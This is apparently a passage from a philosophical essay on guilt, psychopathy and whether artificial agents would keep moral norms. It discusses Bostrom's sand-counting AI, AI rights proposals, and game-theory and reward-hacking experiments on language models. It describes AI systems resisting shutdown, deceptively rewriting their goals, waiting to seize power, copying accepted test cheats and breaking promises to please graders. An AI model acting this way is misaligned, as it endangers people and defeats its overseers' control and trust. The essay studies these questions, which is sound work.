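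Sentimentalists point to moral dumbfounding. When Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people about someone who cooks and eats human flesh that a research institution was going to throw away, most said it was wrong, and many admitted they couldn't say why. Prinz concludes that emotion alone can produce a moral judgment. May can reply that people often can't report their own inferences, just as they often can't explain the rules of their native grammar. That's reasonable, but the more kinds of unconscious process May counts as reasoning, the less he disagrees with Prinz.

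A more damaging criticism is that psychopaths' problems with reasoning, their executive deficits, go with the reckless side of psychopathy rather than the cold traits that interested moral philosophers. In *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, Coates (2017) argues that rationalists would do better to accept that psychopaths' immorality comes from a lack of feeling, and to say that feelings are part of how people respond to reasons. Coates draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with damage to the front of the brain could discuss a decision intelligently and then make a ruinous choice, apparently because the bad options no longer felt bad.

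Coates's version seems the most defensible form of rationalism in this debate, and a moderate sentimentalist could accept it. On both views, a moral person needs some feeling, not necessarily guilt, that makes other people's interests count in her decisions. Harman's B, who cares about his neighbour's cat, already has such a feeling.

### How to isolate guilt

Psychopaths who feel little guilt usually also feel little empathy or concern for others, show weak fear in some situations, and look after their own futures poorly. Comparing them with ordinary people therefore doesn't isolate the effect of lacking guilt.

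| | Feels guilt | Feels no guilt |
|---|---|---|
| **Concern, fear and planning all normal** | Most people | Harman's B |
| **One or more of them weak** | An impulsive offender who feels terrible afterwards | The textbook psychopath |

Most of the research compares ordinary people with textbook psychopaths. To find out what guilt itself contributes, researchers would have to compare ordinary people with people like B.

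Researchers could begin by measuring guilt separately, as *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* did in a game where one player entrusts money to another. The second player reported how guilty he would have felt if he had returned less. People with more psychopathic traits expected less guilt (a correlation of −0.33), and those who scored higher on one of the two main groups of traits also returned less money (−0.26). But people who expect less guilt may also care less about the other player, so the study doesn't show which of the two affected how much they returned.

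A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose guilt has a correlation of 0.30 with good conduct, concern for others has a correlation of 0.40 with it, and guilt and concern have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. Among people with the same level of concern, the correlation between guilt and good conduct is then:

(0.30 − 0.40 × 0.60)/√[(1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.60²)] ≈ 0.08

Concern accounted for most of the apparent effect of guilt. A study would need nearly 1,200 people to have a good chance of detecting the rest, and most studies of psychopaths include a few dozen.

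Researchers could study fewer people if they looked for people like B directly, and did so outside prisons, because almost everyone in prison has a history of harmful conduct. They would want people who can describe things they have done, agree that those things were wrong, and say they felt no guilt. Friends or partners could help check these accounts. Researchers would then match each person with someone who does feel guilt but has similar concern for others, fear and planning skill, and is as firmly committed to the same standards.

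The researchers could then arrange for people in both groups to harm a stranger slightly by accident, such as by deleting an hour of her work, when they believe nobody will find out. If the people without guilt admitted the harm and repaired it as often as the other group, guilt would have added little in that situation. If they did so only when someone might find out, that would fit Robert Frank's proposal that guilt keeps people honest even when they could cheat undetected. The researchers could also ask people who deal with the participants every day how often they kept their promises over a year or more, since someone might behave well for an afternoon out of curiosity about the experiment.

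## Would an artificial agent have its own reasons to keep moral norms?

Researchers may never find many people who feel no guilt but are otherwise like everyone else. An artificial agent could lack guilt from the start, along with shame, fear and sympathy, because its designers need not build them in. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. It would keep its promises to people only if that helped it count.

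### Can a very intelligent agent have any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an agent whose only final goal is to count grains of sand could be far more intelligent than any human. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it also allows that someone could build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that values human welfare.

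Some philosophers object that a superintelligence would also be good at moral reasoning, and would see that counting sand is not worth much. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that a system could answer every moral question correctly without caring about the answers. Olle Häggström's version of the objection adds moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motive to do it. On this view, if there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, it seems that it must also have some motive to act on them.

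Dung answers that internalism is about what counts as a moral judgment. Suppose a system says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. An internalist will conclude that it never really judged killing to be wrong, but that conclusion does nothing to prevent the killing. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about whether psychopaths who condemn murder really judge it to be wrong.

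Dung looks for evidence about real systems in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase a numerical reward. Designers can make a system very good at collecting almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to circle indefinitely, collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world skills from just any reward. Very capable systems may therefore be much more likely to have some goals than others, and real AI systems need not resemble the sand-counter.

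### Is keeping agreements useful for almost any goal?

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. An agent whose final goal is to count sand, for example, would have a reason to avoid being switched off or reprogrammed to count shells, because either would stop it from counting sand.

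Bostrom leaves keeping agreements off his list, and he seems right to. A reputation for honesty helps an agent only if there is somebody worth dealing with, whereas more computing power would help with the counting regardless of who else was around. He does mention agreements as an exception to the rule that agents will protect their goals. An agent that misses out on good deals because nobody trusts it could have reason to make honouring its commitments a final goal, and to let others check that it had done so.

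Other philosophers doubt that even the five goals are as widely shared as Bostrom thinks. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He argues that the theorems about power-seeking don't adequately support the third claim, partly because many of them consider only agents with little moral understanding or motivation.

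In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would lean towards three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its desires and those that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or greater intelligence. An agent that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, would waste time by stopping to improve its own mind.

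These criticisms make disaster look less inevitable, but they also weaken the argument for cooperation. An agent that doesn't especially want resources has less to gain from trade, and threats won't deter an agent that is indifferent to its own survival. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he values fairness for its own sake. An AI with the same values wouldn't need an instrumental reason to keep moral norms, but his example gives us no reason to expect restraint from an AI without them.

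### Agents that can read each other's code

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson explored Gauthier's ideas by writing simple computer players for one-shot games like the postal swap. Each player could examine the other's program before choosing a move, whereas Gauthier's people are only translucent.

A conditional cooperator in this setting cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson found that a player he called a reciprocal cooperator could do better. It cooperates only when it has to, to get the other player's cooperation. With the payoffs of the postal swap, it gets 1 against a defector and 2 against a conditional cooperator, as a conditional cooperator would. But against an unconditional cooperator, it cheats and gets 3. Despite this, Danielson was willing to call the player moral, since it passes up chances to cheat anyone who makes cooperation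 conditional.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz generalized the idea of code-reading players and called the result program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then chooses a move. The simplest cooperative program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

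This program defects even against a friendly program if that program's code has one extra space. Caspar Oesterheld described a more tolerant program in 2019. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program to find out what it would do against it, then copies that move. When two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, until one of them cooperates without running the other. Every earlier program in the chain copies that move, so both cooperate. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below a half.

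None of this requires guilt, repetition or reputation. Gauthier's critics worried that an agent might reconsider after the other player's parcel had arrived, which a program can't do. But the code that a player shows has to be the code that runs. A ten-line program is much easier to check than a modern AI system, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. Running a copy of the system would reveal more, unless it could tell a test from a real exchange.

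### Changing one's goals to win trust

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop Bostrom's point about trust into a general argument. They imagine an AI that wants only paperclips, and programmers who worry about what it might become and are thinking of turning it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes. This serves its original goal, because it would make no paperclips if they turned it off. Later it includes the rest of humanity in its goals, since people it didn't care about would also have reason to fear it.

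MacIntosh's similar repair of Gauthier's theory requires people to acquire useful preferences at will, which they usually can't do. An AI that could edit its own goals would not have this problem.

Miller and colleagues expect an AI to change its goals in this way only if it cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly see its goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change them. One with a few powerful neighbours would probably change its goals somewhat. If many equally matched AIs were competing to survive, each might have to give up nearly all its original goals to influence the others.

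The new goals needn't be moral ones. An AI could make itself vengeful, so that nobody dared attack it, or make itself hate accepting less than 80 per cent of any deal. Even honesty can be a disadvantage, as Miller and colleagues show with an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI loses 100 if an attacker destroys the castle, and 10 if an attacker who is unsure of the castle's strength only raids the fields. An AI that everyone knows can't lie will announce a strong castle and lose nothing. But if the castle is weak, the attacker infers this from the AI's silence and destroys it, so the AI loses 50 on average. An AI that everyone knows might lie can't convince the attacker of anything, so the attacker only raids the fields and the AI loses 10.

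Pretending to change would often be better for the AI than changing. It could also change sincerely after hiding a virus that will restore its old goals later. Other agents would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. Editable goals also make reputation less useful, because an AI that broke its word can say that it has since rewritten itself. The gain from being trusted would have to be large for an agent to rewrite its goals, because the tendency to preserve them is one of the few that Gallow's analysis supports.

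### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on reading or rewriting anyone's goals. They treat humans and a moderately powerful AI with different goals as two players in a game. Each player can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if both ignore and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack by humans, and current law lets the AI's owners do either.

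Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down would probably not solve this problem. The more such a right benefits the AI, the more humans lose by respecting it, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will. Sometimes no such right would be acceptable to both sides. For example, an AI that can get 1,000 by fighting won't submit for less, and humans who can get 3,000 by leaving it alone won't control it for less. If controlling it yields only 3,999 in total, they can't both get enough.

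A treaty not to attack would be no better, because no one could enforce it in court. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. People could then offer computing power in return for, say, a cure for a cancer, and courts could enforce each deal. Every trade would leave both sides better off, and expecting many more would make attacking less attractive. Punishment can't deter an AI that already expects its owners to shut it down, but property and contracts would give it something to lose by breaking a rule.

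Even with these rights, the game is a stag hunt, so peace isn't guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to have comprehensive privacy, because these could upset the balance.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger property rights for AI systems. They would own the computing resources they need and their weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, and nobody could take these away. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes balancing AI systems' rights against human safety, but concedes that this will work only if humans accept the expense and AI systems accept less freedom in exchange for a place in society. A strategic agent would accept those terms only if it couldn't do better by refusing.

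### When is trade better than taking everything?

A made-up example shows what such an agent would have to compare. Suppose trade with humans is worth 10 to an AI in each period, and after each period there is a 0.9 chance that the trade will continue. In total, the AI can expect:

10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100

The agent could instead try to seize everything, which is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If p is its chance of success, the attempt is worth 500p on average, so trade is better only while p is below 100/500, or 20 per cent. The table shows how this threshold moves when one assumption changes.

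| | Value of trade | Value of a successful seizure | Trade is better while p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| **Trade has a 0.95 chance of continuing** | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| **Seizure destroys half of what the AI wants** | 100 | 250 | 40% |
| **Trade is worth only 2 a period** | 20 | 500 | 4% |

Salib and Goldstein base their hopes on lasting trade and on the destructiveness of war. In their example, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

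But the chance of success may grow. Suppose the AI in the original example has almost no chance now but will have a 60 per cent chance in ten periods' time. An attack will then be worth 300, and continued trade 100. Trading for ten periods is worth about 65 now, and the chance to attack afterwards, if trade lasts that long, adds about 105. This plan is worth about 170, while trading peacefully throughout is worth 100. The AI would behave impeccably until it attacked. Bostrom warns that such an agent's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it could serve its goal better by destroying people. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack first, a danger that Salib and Goldstein recognise.

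Deception also lowers the threshold. If humans miss half of the AI's failed attacks and keep trading with it, a failed attack is worth 50 on average instead of nothing. The AI then does better by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 11 per cent.

Copies can make an attack attractive even when it is much less likely to succeed. Suppose 100 copies of the AI share a goal and each expects 100 from trade. One of them could try to seize everything for the group, which would be worth 50,000 to the shared goal. If humans would respond to a failure by cutting off only the culprit, the group risks 100 of its expected 10,000, and the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 0.25 per cent. If humans would cut off every copy, the threshold goes back to 20 per cent. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal might fail if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies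 of itself.

It is hardest to judge how useful people will be to AI systems that can do everything better than people can. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or maintain 100 servers, and a person can produce 1 design or maintain 10 servers. To maintain 10 servers, the AI would have to give up 10 designs, while the person would give up only 1, so both gain if the AI pays her the value of 5 designs to do it. However, she needs food and land. If the AI could use the same land to produce another 50 designs an hour, it would gain more by taking the land than by hiring her.

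Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI that nobody can punish would often hold back. If people could move to an area that a rival AI controlled, each AI would have reason to steal less. If a single AI dominated the world, it would tax people instead of taking everything, because people who expect to lose everything produce less. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, s what it gets in each later period from people it has ruined, T what it gets in each period by taxing them, and δ the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Taxing is better when:

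δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, then δ must be at least 2/3. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be that patient. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can't punish or escape it. Even if the AI had only one chance to take from people, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on until it paid them in advance.

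Thompson's dominant AI never trades, because taxing people brings in more. He accepts that the same reasoning would apply to a slave-owner who feeds and educates his slaves because they then produce more. Such restraint is hardly a moral norm. The model also assumes that the AI wants what people will produce in future, so ruining them would be wasteful. If it could seize the mine and run it with its own machines, it would be in Big's position, who gained more by burning Little than by dealing with him.

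### Norms among machines and norms towards people

AI systems could have good reasons to keep moral norms with one another but none to keep them with people. A program that cooperates only with identical programs would cheat everyone else, including people. People have no source code for an AI to inspect, and it couldn't run a copy of a person to see what she would do. An AI built like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would also take advantage of anyone committed to treating it well no matter what it did.

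*Against Coercion* offers a reason to expect wider norms. There will probably be many separate AI systems, and they would value a contract as protection against each other as well as against humans. If the same courts and property rules protected everyone, an AI that ignored them when dealing with people might endanger its own protection. That is plausible as long as the rules are the same for everyone, but AI systems might agree on one set of rules for themselves and another for people. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, is most hopeful about a network in which AI systems, people and companies all depend on one another. Such dependence would give AI systems a reason to consider human interests, but Inoue assumes it, and AI systems might need people less as they become more capable.

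An AI that kept every contract might still not care about anybody. An AI that only wants to count grains of sand trades as peacefully as one that values people for their own sake while its chance of seizing everything is 5 per cent, but the two behave differently once that chance reaches 60 per cent.

Miller and colleagues' AI is an exception, because if its change of goals is real, it ends up valuing human welfare for its own sake. It no longer wants to turn people into paperclips, even when it could. Its concern for people is no less real for having begun as a way to make more paperclips, just as parental love is no less real for having evolved. The AI came to care about the programmers, and then about everyone else, because they might have turned it off. It would have had no such reason to care about animals or people not yet born, who couldn't turn it off.

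## Which norms do artificial agents settle on in experiments?

To test these arguments directly, researchers would have to give a capable artificial agent a goal unrelated to people, such as counting grains of sand, and watch which norms it kept. But the most capable systems they can study are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to predict text from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of promises, apologies and complaints about cheats. Companies then train them further to be helpful and honest. So when a model cooperates, it may have worked out that cooperating serves its goals, or it may be doing what people usually do or what its trainers rewarded.

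*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall patterns of human behaviour in cooperation games. We would expect this if the models had learned to cooperate from human writing, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Agents that learn from scratch by reinforcement learning are a cleaner test, because they aren't trained on human writing and so have no existing norms to imitate. But they are far simpler, and most are trained on only one small game.

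### Agents that learn from reward alone

One such game is Cleanup, in which players collect apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes how Hughes and colleagues confirmed in 2018 that the game poses a dilemma for reward-trained agents. In a group of five, an agent did better when all five contributed than when none did, but it did even better when the other four contributed and it did not.

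The usual remedy is to change what the agents want. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes methods that add other agents' rewards to an agent's own. In the postal swap, an agent that counted both players' points equally would always cooperate, even with a cheat, just as a very sympathetic Ann would. However, *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that teams of equally altruistic agents earned relatively high rewards, but some of their members seemed to become lazy. An agent that cares only about the total is indifferent to which agent does the cleaning.

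Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the same idea to a small language model. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either tit-for-tat or another model that was also learning. Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the cooperator scored 0. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't rely on recalling what people write about the prisoner's dilemma.

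One of the moral rewards was the two players' combined score. Another was the model's own score minus a penalty, ξ, each time it defected against an opponent who had cooperated on the previous move. With these payoffs, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in that round whatever the opponent does, so a penalty above 1 outweighs the gain. The model could still defect without penalty against an opponent who had just defected. A model rewarded for the combined score has no reason to defect even then, because cooperating always raises the total by 2.

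The model learned the intended strategies from both kinds of moral reward, even though it was prompted to aim for the highest possible score. Moral rewards could also lead a model to unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games.

The penalty works much like guilt in the evolutionary models, where players lose points for wronging a cooperator. But Tennant and colleagues applied it only during training, and afterwards the model loses nothing when it cheats. The penalty is therefore closer to a childhood punishment that leaves a lasting habit. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to keep a moral rule without feeling anything, but because the designers chose the rule, it doesn't show that the agent would have found it for itself.

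*Pedagogical Games* tested how far the effects of such training carry over to other settings. A model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which a whole group shares the benefit of each contribution, and the games suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect, perhaps because a model can master them by learning how to respond to the other player's last move, which helps little in settings without one.

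Agents can also learn to enforce rules that protect nobody. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents to forage where one kind of berry was poisonous but had a delayed effect. The agents learned to avoid it better when others punished anyone who ate it. They did better still when eating a harmless berry was also taboo, because the pointless rule gave them more practice at enforcement. The designers chose both taboos, but the result suggests that learning to uphold a norm is a separate skill from knowing whether it is worth upholding.

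### Language models in repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4. In each round of their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, players scored 8 each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the other player 0. When an opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round.

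Defecting in the last nine rounds was harsh, but GPT-4 could collect 90 points from those rounds, compared with 72 if it had forgiven the opponent. When the experimenters told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round. But when they mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again.

GPT-4 was worse at taking turns. In a second game, two players were paid only if they chose the same activity. One activity paid the first player 10 and the second player 7, and the other paid the reverse. People often alternate, which gives each an average of 8.5. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing the activity that paid it more, so they matched only half the time and it averaged 5. By the fifth round it could correctly predict its partner's next choice, but it acted on the prediction only when the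 experimenters asked it to predict before choosing. The research on psychopathy found a similar gap between knowing how a pattern of cooperation works and being guided by it.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 newer models on 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

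The cheaper models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the most advanced played only the fixed strategies, with a single trial of each pairing. But tougher opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, because it cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection.

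The models knew that they would play ten rounds, which makes the last round especially informative. In the standard version of Affonso's game, mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector 5. These are the scores that three simple strategies would get against tit-for-tat:

| | Points in ten rounds |
|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 14 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 |
| **Cooperate nine times, then defect** | 32 |

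GPT-5 Nano played almost exactly like the first strategy and would lose badly as a result. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was closest to the third. It cooperated in more than half its games up to the ninth round but never in the tenth and last, as we would expect from an agent that cooperates only for the sake of future rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, whereas people usually do so only 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

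Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training led its models to value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may simply not have reasoned backwards from the last round. Either way, differences in intelligence don't easily explain why cooperation varied so much between companies. The models were much more alike in games of coordination and strategic depth. Across successive OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while across Google's it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. If any sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at cooperation by reasoning, we would expect the companies' models to move in the same direction.

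de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a similar split in a 20-round game that paid 5 each for cooperating, 3 each for defecting, and 7 and 2 if only one player defected. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 together cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an exploitative one. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, which doesn't fit its behaviour in Affonso's games. So even a model's last-round behaviour seems to depend on the way the experimenters present the game, and it would be rash to call it the model's character.

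### Cooperation that helps nobody

An agent that cooperates for strategic reasons should cooperate less when those reasons disappear. People did so in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), where their cooperation rate fell from 56.1 to 28.5 per cent when they no longer kept the same partner. Most of the language models either remained highly cooperative or cooperated more. One model, Phi, increased its cooperation rate from 28 to 50 per cent, and another, Qwen, cooperated in every round, with or without a fixed partner.

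*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a sharper test, a ten-round game in which six copies of a model start with 40 units each. In every round, each copy contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund ends up below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Reaching 120 takes 20 units from each copy if they all contribute equally.

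The group does better by paying to reach the target only if p is above a half. Each player keeps 20 units if everybody pays an equal share. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of 40(1 − p), which is 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. When p is zero, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so every unit paid in is wasted.

Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an average of 20.9 units, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, Qwen3-235B 18.0 and Grok 4.20 37.4. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. Neither self-interest nor kindness can explain these contributions, since they benefited no one.

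Most of the models still paid when the experimenters used neutral wording instead of saying that the group "must" reach the target, so obedience alone may not explain the payments. But when the experimenters told each model that only its own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku's payments at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4. Both still paid about 20 when the risk was 10 per cent, although a very cautious player might do the same. Three of the models could usually identify which strategy had the higher average payoff at a given risk, but they paid much the same amount whichever strategy it was.

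Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default. The models seem to have learned to contribute a fair share without clearly understanding what it is for. Many people follow norms this way, and a default can be more dependable than a calculation because it persists even when cheating would be safe. But this default may not be very dependable, since a single sentence about the goal changed it so much. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) likewise found that language models often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoffs, even in games with an explicitly moral setting.

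### Learning norms from one another

Groups of language models can form conventions that nobody gave them. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues paired models from a larger group, had each pick a name from a list, and rewarded them if the names matched. Each model remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the group settled on one name. As with driving on the left or the right, nobody gains by breaking the convention once it exists. A harder test is whether models also learn from each other to break a rule.

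*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The models had to write code that would pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. A model could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. The instructions forbade this and told models to report any task they couldn't complete.

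GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put copies of it in teams that could see a record of each member's earlier work. Of the copies that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a single session of a model, and about 16,000 of them were GPT-5.6 Luna. The 94 per cent figure applies only to that model. Other OpenAI models and two small open models were also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, by varying amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

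Vaid's main explanation is that the models took acceptance as permission. They often gave this as their reason, and they copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected. A single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Even when models worked alone with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after merely reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

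But the record also showed the models how to cheat, which must have helped, since no honest solution could pass. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 models that then saw them still cheated, which permission can't easily explain.

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. After a warning, 20 per cent of the models cheated if the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 per cent if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Models that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, even with nothing on record to copy (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of models that had started with an empty record). Most of this difference disappeared when a new copy of the model took over with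 only the first copy's notes.

Models can evidently learn a norm from their peers very quickly, but which norm they learn depends on what the group can do without consequences. The written rule never changed, and the models could read it throughout. People also break rules more readily when they see others doing so, and guilt is one thing that might stop them. Claude Opus 5.5 also refrained, so a model can resist the influence of peers who break a rule, but this doesn't establish whether anything like guilt was involved.

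### Keeping a promise because the grader likes it

Companies train language models partly by having an automatic grader score their answers. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two behaviors look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders valued finishing the task. They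 then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version** | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
| **Later version** | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

The later version usually kept its promises in one column and usually broke them in the other, depending largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The gap between the two columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a wider set of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew, though not equally in every task.

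The later version of o3 mostly kept its word only when it expected honesty to score well, much as a person might follow a rule only for fear of punishment. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether such a model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also tested unfinished versions, without the safety training that the finished product had.

The result still makes good behaviour in other experiments harder to interpret. Some models recognised that they were being tested and sided with users because they thought graders would reward that. A model that cooperates in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma may likewise be doing so because it thinks an examiner will read the results.

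### Remorse in words and in function

In the experiments by de Melo and colleagues, the partner had a face that could show joy, anger or regret. The older models cooperated more with partners whose expressions suggested goodwill. Expressions had no overall effect on the newer models, though they still mattered in some conditions. When one partner cheated and then looked sorry, Claude 4.6 wrote that the expression "suggests genuine remorse" but that it had to punish the cheating anyway, which is reasonable if the partner might be faking.

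Claude also wrote about its own remorse after exploiting a partner in the first round. It decided to cooperate in the second, partly because this "signals remorse for exploiting their cooperation". Much like the guilt-prone players in the evolutionary models, it acknowledged the wrong and tried to make up for it. But it described remorse as something to signal in order to repair the partnership. A model trained on millions of apologies could also write this without any corresponding internal state, and de Melo and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

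Researchers can get better evidence by looking inside a model. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when Llama-3.1-8B had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, the model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label, but the estimates overlap enough that the difference may be due to chance. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers went further with Claude Fable 5, finding an internal representation of the grader and pushing the model's activity away from it. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

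The same method could test for a functional counterpart of guilt, an internal state that arises from a model's own wrongdoing and leads it to confess or repair the damage. Researchers would look for activity that appears when the model has broken a promise, but not when somebody else has or when the model has made a harmless mistake. They would then strengthen or suppress that activity and see whether the model became more or less likely to confess, including when it had evidence that nobody would find out. To check whether the model was confessing to please a grader, they could repeat the test on copies that expected the grader to reward silence.

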